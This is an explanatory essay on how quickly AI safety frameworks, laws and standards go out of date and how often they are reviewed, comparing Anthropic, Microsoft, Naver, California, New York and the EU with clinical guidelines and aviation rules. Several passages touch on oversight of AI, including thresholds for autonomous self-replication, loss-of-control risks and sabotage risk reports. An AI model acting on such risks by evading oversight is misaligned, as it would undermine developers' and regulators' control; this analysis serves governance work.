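# How fast AI governance documents go out of date, and how often they should be reviewed

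## What it means for a governance document to be out of date

Companies, legislatures and standards bodies write AI governance documents to set out how developers should test AI systems for danger, what limits they should keep to and what they should report. The first company policies of this kind appeared in 2023. Models have changed a great deal since then, and a rule that suited one generation may be of little use for the next. The documents therefore need regular review, though how often is an open question. Medical researchers have been measuring a similar problem in treatment guidelines for more than twenty years.

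Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, ran into this problem early in 2026. Its policy at the time, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), set several capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company would strengthen its safeguards. One was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level ...". Because that is hard to test directly, Anthropic would treat the threshold as out of reach as long as a model could not handle a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The test could show that a model was below the threshold, but not that it had reached it.

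Nine months after that version took effect, Claude Opus 4.6 roughly passed. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card, the testing report that accompanies a release, and said it had relied instead on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. According to the company, none of the 16 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had gone back to five employees to clarify their initial, less reassuring answers, and one of them never answered the question directly. The lowest option on the form was "unlikely", defined as anything under 50%, so an employee who saw a 40% chance would have ticked the same box as one who saw no chance. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely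 because of its own tests and months of public use of the model. It judged Anthropic's published evidence inadequate.

The threshold may still have been right, and Anthropic defended it in the system card as a very high bar that short tasks do not reach. But the test was out of date. The company had partly foreseen this, since its 2025 policy promised to begin testing for the full threshold once models reached the stand-in. When they did, it had only a survey. A document or provision is out of date when its authors would write it differently given what is now known, so one part of a policy can go out of date while the sentence next to it stays good.

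### Who writes the documents and who can change them

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does about the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) counted twelve companies with one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the Korean firm Naver and the chipmaker NVIDIA. All twelve frameworks mention updates. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how the frameworks change, notes that regulators, auditors and the public read them to learn what a developer has promised.

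A company can change its framework as soon as its leaders agree. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to help oversee it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on Anthropic's policy, Holden Karnofsky (2026) pointed out that the company had always been free to revise it, though readers easily got the impression that it was binding. Some changes are even less formal. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced with altered text at the same web address or under the same version label.

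Laws and codes are harder to change. A legislature has to take an amendment through the same kind of votes as the original law. California's Senate Bill 53, the main American example, requires a large developer to publish a framework, comply with it, and publish the new text with a justification within thirty days of any material modification. In the European Union, companies may sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a way of meeting some of their obligations under the AI Act. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, which took about nine months, according to their statement on a website of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Regulators use these texts to judge developers, who use them to learn their obligations.

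In technical standards, committees of specialists agree on a common way of making, testing or managing something. Manufacturers, test laboratories and buyers depend on these standards, often without reading the reasoning behind them. Standards change slowly because the committee has to agree on each revision. *Review of European Standards*, from CEN, one of Europe's official standards bodies, requires a systematic review to begin five years after publication, or earlier if the responsible committee, a member or the European Commission asks for one.

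The three kinds of document depend on one another. California and the EU now attach legal duties to company frameworks, so an outdated framework also leaves regulators with an outdated record. Anthropic has dealt with this partly by keeping its voluntary policy separate from the documents it writes to comply with the law, so it has two sets of text to keep accurate.

### Review, revision and being out of date

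A review checks whether a document is still right, and it can be complete without a revision, which is a change to the text. For example, when the international standards body ISO finishes reviewing a standard, it may confirm the standard as it stands, amend or revise it, or withdraw it.

A company can also revise a document that is still right. In April 2026 Anthropic changed the wording of its threshold for automated AI research because readers had found the old wording ambiguous. A phrase about squeezing two years of progress into one could have meant doubling the pace at which AI improves, or merely doubling the output of each researcher. Anthropic (2026), on the web page where it logs changes to the policy, explained that it had always meant the first and that the edit did not significantly change the substance. (The changelog inside the policy is a little less sure and concedes "some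 substantive changes", so the line between clarifying and changing is not always clean.)

Anthropic warned in the system card for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, that ruling out the thresholds with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. It left the text of the two-to-eight-hour test unchanged until it rewrote the whole policy in late February 2026.

Counting revisions is a poor way to measure how fast documents expire, because a revision may not fix any problem and faulty provisions can stay in place for a long time. Excluding cosmetic edits helps. Zhu calls a change material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses or what consequence follows. But a material change might correct an old mistake, respond to new evidence or simply relax a promise that had become inconvenient, and readers can rarely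 tell which from the text alone.

### How a provision goes wrong

A provision can go out of date when the facts behind it change, or when its authors come to understand those facts differently. Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, treated a model's ability to replicate itself and adapt without human help as grounds for stronger safeguards. A year later, the company had concluded that this ability did not call for them at the level first described, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further testing. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records this decision. It also records that the company removed some exact testing rules, such as using 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities, because specific methods can become outdated when new research arrives.

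A test can also become too easy to distinguish between models. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of the hacking exercises in Cybench when it had thirty attempts at each, so a much stronger model would get about the same score. Anthropic acknowledged that it could no longer use its existing benchmarks to track progress in this field. A rule that relies on such a test can become ineffective even if everything it says is still true.

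Those hacking results also showed a gap in the policy's coverage. Anthropic had put cyber operations on a watch list in 2025, promising continued assessment but setting no threshold. When Opus 4.6 showed hacking skills that the company had expected only later, the policy had no provision for what to do next. Anthropic still put money into harder tests and closer monitoring. Such gaps differ between companies. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation of people, while Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

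Practice can also drift from a document's text. After its first year under the policy, Anthropic reviewed its record and found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It had also replaced the policy's placeholder tasks with others it considered better, without updating the policy. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed testing. The longer interval may well have been sensible. But a gap between text and practice can mean either that a rule is outdated or that someone is breaking a good rule, and a company that assesses its own compliance has an obvious reason to prefer the first explanation.

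Finally, a document can go out of date because the law changes. A framework from 2024 predates Senate Bill 53, so it may leave out something the developer must now publish, even if its tests are as good as when it was written.

Some of these failures are easier to spot than others. A new law has a date on it, and a saturated test shows up in the scores, but a reviewer who only rereads the document will not find a missing risk, because the text doesn't mention it.

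### Why clinical guidelines are the comparison

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations, usually from a panel of clinicians and research specialists, on how to care for patients with a given condition. Doctors act on it without going back to the underlying studies. It is fairly similar to a safety framework in that experts write down their best judgement on changing evidence, and other people rely on it after the evidence has changed. Guidelines are a useful comparison because researchers have measured how long they last. *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline* (Martínez García, Pardo-Hernández and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier finding that about a fifth of recommendations were out of date within three years.

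The comparison with medicine is imperfect. Those researchers define the "time of validity" as the time from publication until someone identifies relevant new evidence. This is a looser test than whether the authors would now write something different, since new evidence may not change the advice. Medical evidence also comes mostly from published studies that anyone can find, while much of the evidence about an AI model is held by the company that built it and wrote the framework.

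### How to measure a lifetime

Suppose a researcher follows ten documents. Four go out of date, at 6, 12, 18 and 24 months after publication. The other six are still up to date when the study ends, which is 15 months after publication for three of them and 30 months for the other three.

Nobody knows when the six surviving documents will go out of date, only that they had not done so by a certain age. Statisticians call such cases censored. Counting all six as permanent successes gives a survival rate of 60%, which is too high because three of them had only 15 months in which to go out of date. Excluding those three leaves three survivors out of seven, or 43%, which is too low because it ignores the 15 months that each excluded document survived.

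The Kaplan–Meier method is the usual way to handle documents that are still current when observation ends. It counts each document until it expires or the researcher can no longer observe it. At each age when a document expires, the researcher multiplies the estimated share surviving so far by the share of documents still in the count that did not expire at that age.

| Age | Still right and in view just before | Go out of date | Share still valid |
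|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 12 months | 9 | 1 | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
| 18 months | 5 | 1 | 80% × 4/5 = 64% |
| 24 months | 4 | 1 | 64% × 3/4 = 48% |

The number of documents falls from nine to five between the second and third rows because one expired and the three young documents could be observed only up to 15 months. The last column, plotted against age, is the survival curve. The median lifetime is the age at which the curve first falls to 50% or below, here 24 months.

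The obsolescence rate is the chance per year that a still-valid document goes out of date. Four documents expired over a combined 195 months (16.25 years) of being valid and under observation, which gives a rate of about 0.25 per year. A steady rate of 0.25 means a 22% chance in any one year, because fewer documents remain valid as the year goes on. If the rate *r* never changed, the share still valid after *t* years would be e^(−*rt*) and the median would be 0.69/*r*, or about 2.8 years. The curve gave a median of two years. With only ten documents, the gap could easily be luck, or it could mean that documents expire faster as they age, in which case old ones need checking more often than new ones.

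Two problems particularly affect estimates of how long AI governance documents last. First, the documents are young, so many are censored, meaning that they have not yet been observed to go out of date and their full lifetimes are unknown. Second, researchers seldom see when a provision fails, only when someone later noticed or changed the text, so lifetimes calculated from revision dates will tend to be too long.

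### Four positions on when to review

Some people want reviews at fixed intervals, whether or not anything looks wrong. According to the law firm Kennedys, the EU Code includes an assessment at least every twelve months. Others want to name in advance the developments that would force a review, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* advises companies to state any such trigger points. Supporters of continuous updating would search for new evidence all the time and change single provisions as it arrives, as medicine does with its "living" guidelines. Still others would revise rarely, because it is hard to hold anyone to a promise they keep rewriting. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, raises the related worry that other companies would treat Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

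## The case for review on fixed dates

If a policy calls for review after a major advance, somebody has to decide what counts as major, and that person usually works for the company that wrote the policy. Even an honest employee may find reasons to wait, because a review takes people away from the next release and may lead to stricter rules. A fixed date removes that decision and makes lateness easy to see. When Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its deadline, the company could measure and report even that small delay, whereas nobody can measure how many days late a company was in noticing a major advance.

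Fixed dates also prompt a review when nothing has visibly gone wrong. A risk missing from a framework may produce no incident until it causes harm, but a scheduled review gives people a chance to look for it. Developers also benefit from knowing when the rules might change. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter made this argument in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website and asked for regular reviews, such as every two years.

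The weakness of fixed dates is that they take no account of how fast AI is moving. Anthropic's stand-in test for automated research lasted nine months, so a review on the policy's first anniversary would have come about three months too late. If provisions go out of date at random times, the average delay before review is half the review interval, which is six months under a yearly rule, and the delay can be as long as a year. Many yearly clauses therefore also provide for early review.

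### What the current texts require

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a signatory assesses its framework at least every twelve months, counted from when it places the model on the market. If a signatory has several models, the wording leaves unclear which release the twelve months run from. The signatory checks whether the framework suits its models now and as it expects to develop and use them over the next twelve months. It also lists every lapse since the last assessment, with reasons, and plans a remedy if more lapses seem likely.

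Looking a year ahead partly makes up for the long interval between reviews, because a developer can replace a test before it fails. However, Anthropic foresaw that its stand-in test would stop being useful and still had no better test ready.

California's rule is much shorter. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, added by Senate Bill 53, requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It does not list what the review should cover. The framework must describe how the developer will revisit it, but the developer chooses the method.

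New York copied California's clause almost word for word into its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The current wording comes from amendments in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. These take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so New York's deadlines do not apply yet.

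The table lists these rules alongside the review clauses for the EU's own texts, technical standards and one company's framework. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI.

| Document under review | Interval | Who reviews | What the reviewer must publish or send | If the date passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
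| Company frameworks under the EU Code | At least every 12 months | The signatory | Any update, with a changelog, to the EU's AI Office within five business days | The Code sets no penalty of its own; the Commission monitors adherence |
| Company frameworks under SB 53 | At least once a year | The developer | Any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | No specific fine, unless the developer also breaks its own framework |
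| Company frameworks under the RAISE Act (from January 2027) | At least once a year | The developer | As in California | As in California, with higher fines for repeat violations |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | At least once a year | The company | Material changes, where SB 53 applies | Possible fine, where SB 53 applies |
| The EU Code itself | At least every two years | The AI Office | Any updated text, to signatories | The existing Code stands |
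| The EU AI Act | Yearly for its lists of banned and high-risk uses; every four years for the whole Act, from 2029 | The European Commission | Findings to the European Parliament and the Council | The Act stands |
| ISO standards | At least every five years | The responsible committee and national members | The decision to confirm, revise or withdraw | The standard stands until there is a decision |
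| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (2023) | Formal review by 2028 | NIST, with public input | No set document | The framework stands |

Documents closer to the technology have shorter review intervals, which makes sense because a law that sets broad duties should stay current longer than a test score. But laws also contain details that age quickly. New York, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a more efficient training method could produce an equally dangerous model with fewer.

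Legislators in both states expect this kind of problem. The National Law Review reports that California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year from January 2027. New York's new AI office has to include any recommended changes in a yearly report from 2028. Neither legislature has to act on the advice.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks this can work in a state but would fail in Washington. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, while Congress can take years to update a law even when most people agree on the change. The group wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which models and developers the law covers. New York has moved in this direction by giving its financial regulator broad rulemaking power.

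The two-year review of the EU Code is weaker than it looks, because the AI Act only tells the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the Code's review "as appropriate". The two-year figure comes from a European Commission web page, the *General FAQ* (2025). The first review is due by July 2027, counting from the Code's publication in July 2025. If the AI Office then updates the Code, signatories are invited to sign the new version. They can also withdraw at any time, but would then have to show in another way that they comply with the Act.

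### How enforceable the dates are

A fixed review date is easy to enforce only if there is something to inspect when it arrives. In California, a developer that reviews its framework and leaves it unchanged does not have to publish anything, so outsiders cannot tell a careful review from no review at all. The EU Code has a similar gap, because its five-day rule covers the framework and its updates but does not mention the assessment. The AI Office could ask for the assessment but would not receive it automatically.

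When an ISO committee confirms a standard unchanged, ISO adds the year of the review to the standard's web page, so readers can see that the review happened and how it ended. California could copy this with almost no extra work by making developers publish one dated sentence a year giving the result of their review.

The fines also have a gap, because they do not explicitly cover a missed yearly review. Under the California Legislature's *California § 22757.15* (2025), the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. A developer that missed a review would probably risk a fine only if it had written the review into its own framework. Even that is uncertain, as Stelling,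 Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that what counts as a violation of a framework "remains legally unclear". New York's list of violations is the same, with fines of up to $3 million after the first violation.

This gives companies an awkward incentive to leave review intervals out of their frameworks. A company that promises a review every six months could be fined for missing one, while a company that states no interval may not be. A cautious lawyer would advise promising no more than the law requires.

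Deadlines for handing over a document are stronger. California and New York both require large developers to send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A developer that fails to send one can face a fine. In California, the developer may choose another "reasonable schedule" as long as it tells officials in writing. In New York, the state office has to agree to the change, so the developer can't put the date off on its own.

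### Microsoft's move from six months to twelve

In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), Microsoft promised to hold "an explicit discussion on how this framework may need to be improved" every six months. The 2026 version changed this to at least every twelve months. The changelog entry, "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", does not mention that the interval had doubled, and Zhu classed the change as a weakening that Microsoft had only partly announced.

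No law required Microsoft to lower its commitment to one review a year, since reviews every six months would have met the yearly minimum in both California and the EU. The company may have had good reasons, since one thorough review a year could serve several regulators at once and do more good than two hurried ones. The change came within weeks of California's fines taking effect, which may be a coincidence. Microsoft gave no explanation beyond the changelog entry.

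It is also hard to know what was lost with the change. The first six-month discussion was due in August 2025, but the changelog has no entry between the two versions. The discussion may have led to no revisions, or it may never have happened.

Microsoft loosened a second schedule in the same revision. The 2025 version required the company to repeat its deeper assessments of dangerous capabilities at least every six months. The 2026 version instead requires them when a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, for example after significant further training. Microsoft attributes this in its changelog to "emerging industry standards". A model that Microsoft doesn't modify might therefore never get a second full assessment, even if researchers discover new ways to draw out its abilities. The company kept a lighter screening test at least every six months, which reduces that risk.

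Other changes were improvements. Microsoft promised to publish all material revisions within thirty days, whereas the old text promised to do so only "where appropriate". It added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of tracked risks, although it is still working out how to test for them and has set no thresholds. Zhu counted 21 material changes, of which nine weakened or removed a commitment, four strengthened one and eight were new.

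The revision also tied the framework's scope to the law. In 2025 Microsoft screened any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, along with others it expected to be highly capable, and promised to revisit that threshold as training became more efficient. The 2026 version instead covers models that fall under laws such as the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, plus models Microsoft has substantially fine-tuned. Microsoft no longer has to maintain its own definition, but if the legal definitions go out of date, much of its scope will too.

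Some signs suggest that the legal minimum is becoming the standard commitment. Google DeepMind has a yearly review clause, and New York adopted California's interval. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers based mainly on the EU Code and SB 53, also includes framework assessments "at least annually". METR cautions that the template is not what it would recommend without regulation.

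Evidence from company practice suggests the opposite. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and Google DeepMind revised its framework after seven months. Companies also relaxed their schedules before these laws existed, as Anthropic did with its testing interval in 2024. Naver dropped a goal of quarterly evaluations in July 2026, but said it was switching to criteria based on context, use and impact.

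Microsoft is only one case, but it suggests that a legal minimum can lead a company to weaken a more ambitious written promise. The way California words its fines makes this more likely. A yearly minimum is still an improvement for a company that had set no review date.

### Expiry unless renewed

Some organisations go further and let a document lapse unless somebody renews it. The American Academy of Pediatrics does this with its policy statements, which expire five years after publication unless the academy reaffirms, revises or retires them. Automatic expiry gives the people who want to keep a document a reason to review it on time, whereas a document with an ordinary review date stays in place if everyone forgets the review.

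Legislatures call this a sunset clause. One of the best-known examples is section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in October 2001. The section widened the FBI's power to obtain business records through a secret court, and was set to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress renewed it in 2006 and made most of the Act's other expiring surveillance powers permanent. Congress then extended section 215 several more times with little change.

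In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the US government was using Section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The section lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress restored it in a form that banned bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020, when the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal.

The expiry date reliably forced Congress to vote, but for a decade the votes mostly renewed the existing provisions. The biggest reform required both a leak and a deadline. The 2020 lapse also shows that a provision can disappear because legislators ran out of time or goodwill, whether or not it was out of date.

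Under New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The safety framework, which is more likely to affect people's safety, has no expiry date.

Extending expiry to safety frameworks would need some care, because an expired framework might release the developer from its promises and so reward it for missing the review. When medical advice expires, by contrast, doctors lose a recommendation that might be wrong. New York's disclosure rule avoids rewarding lateness because a late company loses its permission to operate. A legislature could avoid it for safety frameworks by keeping the old one binding until the developer has reviewed it.

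## The case for review when a set event occurs

AI governance documents go out of date because of events such as a company training a much stronger model, researchers finding a new way to draw out a model's abilities, or a safeguard failing. These events come at irregular intervals, so a yearly review can fall eleven months after a jump in capability, and the next may come when nothing more has changed. Some people therefore favour triggers, which are events defined in advance that require an early review.

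Two of Anthropic's releases show why a single review interval works poorly. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, was a small improvement on Claude Opus 4, which had come out about three months earlier, so a full round of danger testing would probably have taught the company little. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 roughly passed the stand-in test for automated research and showed hacking skills that the company had not expected until later.

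A review triggered by a set event also has a clear starting point. If a test has stopped working, reviewers already know which provision needs attention, whereas in an annual review they have to start with the whole document.

Some triggers require new tests of a model, and others require a review of the document. New tests can show that a document is out of date, as they did with Opus 4.6. But a developer could run every test on time and never ask whether the policy behind the tests still makes sense.

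### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Until February 2026, Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had gone through a full assessment. Under its 2025 policy, a model counted as "notably more capable" if its "effective compute" had risen at least fourfold, or if it had accumulated six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements (three months in the first version of the policy). The company's designated safety officer could also order a full assessment at any time. If none of these applied, the policy required no further testing.

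Otherwise, the company had to identify the most likely routes to harm, test a version of the model without its safety training, and estimate how much the scores would rise with further work. It aimed to finish within about a month. If the company could not show that the model was well below a capability threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed that threshold.

Effective compute combines the amount of computing used in training with improvements in the training method. It has risen by a factor of *K* if the new model performs as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have with *K* times the training compute. Suppose a company trains a successor with twice as many operations, using a method that needs half the computing for the same performance. The successor performs like the old model with 2 × 2 = 4 times the compute, so it meets the trigger. Under a legal threshold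 based only on the number of operations, like New York's, compute would have only doubled.

The six-month interval covered improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting or software that lets a model use tools. Anthropic had no good measure of these improvements, so it used calendar time.

Anthropic estimated in the policy that the computing used to train leading models grew about 4.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, and that better algorithms added the equivalent of another 2.8-fold a year, for a combined rise of about 11.8-fold a year. At that pace a fourfold rise takes ln 4 / ln 11.8 ≈ 0.56 years, or nearly seven months. This suggests that the six-month deadline would usually have come first, and that the fourfold rule mostly guarded against a sudden jump. If AI progress doubled in speed, a fourfold rise would take a little over three months, and the fourfold rule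 would apply before the deadline.

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) shows the rule in use. The company reported that Opus 4.1 met neither criterion relative to Opus 4, so its policy required no new evaluations, though it ran automated tests. The statement gives no figure for the rise in effective compute, so readers cannot tell how close the model came to that threshold.

Outsiders could not have calculated the figure either, because Anthropic planned to track effective compute on its own weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. Anthropic called the method an open research question and warned that it might replace the measure.

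Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) does not include the fourfold rule. The company now publishes a Risk Report, a public assessment of the risks of its models, every three to six months. It also publishes a discussion when it releases a model it determines to be "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report. If a model is used only internally but could add significant risk, the company has 30 days after determining this to publish the discussion. The changelog describes this version as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a separate post for the reasoning.

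This made Anthropic's review schedule firmer but its trigger for review vaguer. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged the model "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, the company's strongest generally available model. Such a judgement can take account of more than a single number can. The fourfold rule could have missed a dangerous new skill in a model with only slightly more effective compute, unless the safety officer stepped in. But outsiders would find it much harder to show that a company has misapplied the word "significantly" than to show that it has misapplied a fourfold threshold.

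AI progress has remained hard to quantify since the old trigger was dropped. In version 3.4, Anthropic says its threshold for automated research would be met if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. In the policy's example, a normal year might bring three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain, while a year at double speed would bring about an 81-fold gain. Anthropic has revised this threshold more than once and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

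### Naver's sixfold rule

Naver (2024) set a similar rule in its first AI Safety Framework. It aimed to evaluate its most capable systems every three months for the risk that people might lose control of them, and sooner if performance rose sixfold. It suggested estimating performance from the amount of computing used in training.

The framework did not define performance, so the rule was hard to apply. A model that answers half the questions on a test correctly cannot improve sixfold on that test. Training compute is easy to count, but it leaves out the algorithmic improvements that Anthropic tried to include in its measure. A sixfold rise in compute also does not make a model six times better at any particular task.

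Naver moved away from this approach in July 2026, when it adopted criteria of context, use and impact. Its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) includes a taxonomy of risks and a matrix for assessing impact. Song Dae-seop, who leads the company's AI safety policy, said the task had grown from making one model safe to running services that combine several models for tens of millions of people (Lee, 2026, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework*).

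Capability triggers can miss risks that come from how a model is used. A company can create a new risk by putting an existing model into a shopping service or giving it access to payments, without any change in the model's measured performance. But a review based on context needs its own triggers, such as a new type of user or a new tool, or it will depend on somebody happening to notice the change.

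### The "materially undermined" clause

The EU Code of Practice uses a general standard, whereas Anthropic and Naver used numerical ones. A signatory must reassess its framework before its twelve-month review is due if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework's adequacy, or its adherence to the framework, has been materially undermined. Google DeepMind's framework contains a similar condition.

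The clause is about the document itself, so it covers problems that a model test would miss, such as a new kind of risk or a change in how the company works. Because it mentions adherence, it also applies when the text is sound but staff have stopped following the document.

The "reasonable grounds" wording may also be stronger than it looks. Anthropic has to publish a discussion only once it "determines" that a model is significantly more capable, whereas "reasonable grounds" could be judged by what a sensible company would have concluded from the evidence it had. The EU's AI Office could in principle argue that the grounds existed months before the signatory acknowledged them, but it would first have to ask for the internal evidence.

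METR's template for developers shows how a company might combine a broad standard with specific triggers. The developer does a yearly assessment and updates its framework whenever material changes could undermine it. During development, it runs light tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each round of later training, and before giving a model new tools or opening it to new teams. A full assessment follows any material change in what the model can do or in the assumptions behind the decision to accept its risks. METR leaves a blank for the developer to justify the trigger points it chooses.

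### Reconsidering thresholds when safeguards change

In March 2025 Anthropic promised to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of required safeguards. This replaced an earlier promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one. Anthropic said thresholds do not naturally fall into groups, so working level by level added needless complexity.

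This trigger is hard to miss, because a company knows when it has upgraded its safeguards and usually announces it. The first occasion for review came within two months, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stronger "ASL-3" protections as a precaution. As with Microsoft's six-month discussion, outsiders cannot tell whether the review took place, because the changelog records no change to the thresholds between then and the rewrite of February 2026.

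The trigger was also poorly timed for the next problem. Anthropic's strongest models were already under ASL-3 when Opus 4.6 outgrew the stand-in test in February 2026, so there was no upgrade to set off a review. The 2026 rewrite then stopped defining fixed lists of safeguards for future models, so there is no longer a clear "next set" to wait for.

### Older rules in aviation and medicine

Aviation has a stricter way of handling change. Engineers who write aircraft software use other software tools to build and check it, and an aviation standard called DO-330 covers how to qualify those tools, which means showing that they can be trusted for the job. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, drew on a handbook by Pothon and colleagues to set out when a qualified tool needs to qualify again:

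- If the tool, its requirements, its records, the level of qualification and the setting in which engineers use it are all the same, it keeps its status.
- If only the setting has changed, the tool keeps its status as long as the company seeking certification shows that the new setting is equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply.
- If the tool itself has changed, it must qualify again, but only for the parts that an analysis of the change shows to be affected.

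A change matters, whatever its size, if it alters the connection between the tool's output and the safety goal that the output supports. The burden of proof also falls on the company, so a regulator does not have to show that something has gone wrong.

Under a rule like this, Anthropic would have had to show that its two-to-eight-hour test could still distinguish safe models from dangerous ones before relying on it for a stronger model. It could not have shown this for Opus 4.6, because the model roughly passed. The rule would also have exposed the same problem with the hacking exercises, since Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of them.

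But almost every new model changes the setting, so a strict version of the rule would require a review at every release. To limit the work, METR's template exempts a model from its six-monthly full assessment if the developer considers it similarly safe or safer. That would give companies a reason to describe new models as similar to old ones. The incentive is manageable in aviation because an outside authority judges the argument, whereas most AI developers judge their own.

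In the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI describes in advance how its algorithm may change and what level of performance would require it to return to the agency. Zietsman considers this the closest any regulator has come to a document that states the limits of its own validity.

A frontier safety framework could work in a similar way. It might let staff replace a test that has become too easy with a harder one for the same skill, but require them to send any change to a threshold to the board. This would have covered Anthropic's replacement of its placeholder tasks in 2024. However, the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, whereas no California official approves a framework before it takes effect, so a company could give itself a very long list of permitted changes.

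### Whether AI documents say when they lapse

Zietsman argues that no AI governance instrument states when it stops being valid, and that the default is "implicit permanent validity". To pass his test, a document must name the events that end its validity, the time after which somebody must recheck it even if none of those events has occurred, and who is responsible for starting the check.

Zietsman's claim is too strong if it applies to every AI governance instrument. The EU Code names an event, sets a limit of twelve months and makes the signatory responsible. METR's template puts the yearly assessment and the early trigger in the framework itself, and California requires a framework to describe how the developer will revisit it. These last two examples answer an objection Zietsman might raise, that the Code imposes a duty on the company while he is asking about the contents of the document.

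Zietsman's evidence comes from files of instructions for AI systems, the kind that tell a coding assistant how to behave, and not from company safety policies. He had AI models score 34 of these files, and all 34 got zero for stating when they would need rechecking. He designed the scoring system himself and acknowledges that this makes the result partly circular.

The AI rules described here specify when a review is due, but none of them makes a framework lapse if the review never happens.

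Zietsman also raises a harder problem for event triggers: a document can fail without any event. His example is ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Engineers can check that its neural network matches a table of correct responses, but that table assumes perfect sensors, limited manoeuvres and other aircraft that cooperate. If those assumptions stop holding, the safety argument fails even though the network still matches the table. He proposes that documents list their assumptions so that reviewers can check them, but admits that this idea is less developed than reviews triggered by dates or events.

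### Who declares the event

The main objection to event triggers is that the people best placed to notice the event usually have reasons not to declare it. A declaration can mean more testing, stronger safeguards or a delayed release. A company may be able to avoid declaring the event without lying, because most of these events are matters of degree. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but admitted that the assessments behind such decisions were more subjective than it would like.

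| Rule | Event | Who decides that it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Fourfold rise in effective compute | Anthropic, using its own measure |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | "Significantly more capable" model | Anthropic, by judgement |
| Naver, 2024 | Sixfold rise in performance | Naver |
| EU Code | Reasonable grounds to think the framework is materially undermined | The signatory first; the AI Office might disagree |
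| DO-330 | Change to a tool or its setting | The company makes its case to the aviation authority |
| FDA plans | Change outside the agreed plan | The manufacturer, against a plan the FDA has seen |

Writing triggers as numbers leaves less room for argument, but Zhu found that companies repeatedly removed the numbers when they revised commitments about triggers and thresholds. Google DeepMind, for instance, once described a threshold for AI research as substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020 to 2024. The later text refers only to "historical rates", although the company announced that it had sharpened its capability levels.

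Another reply is to act as if the event has happened whenever there is doubt. Under its old policy, Anthropic did this for capability thresholds, and it released Opus 4 under stronger safeguards as a precaution. After Opus 4.5, it also promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so that it would not have to rely only on its judgement about the threshold. This approach is probably the best protection against wishful thinking, but a company that takes it will sometimes adopt safeguards it does not need.

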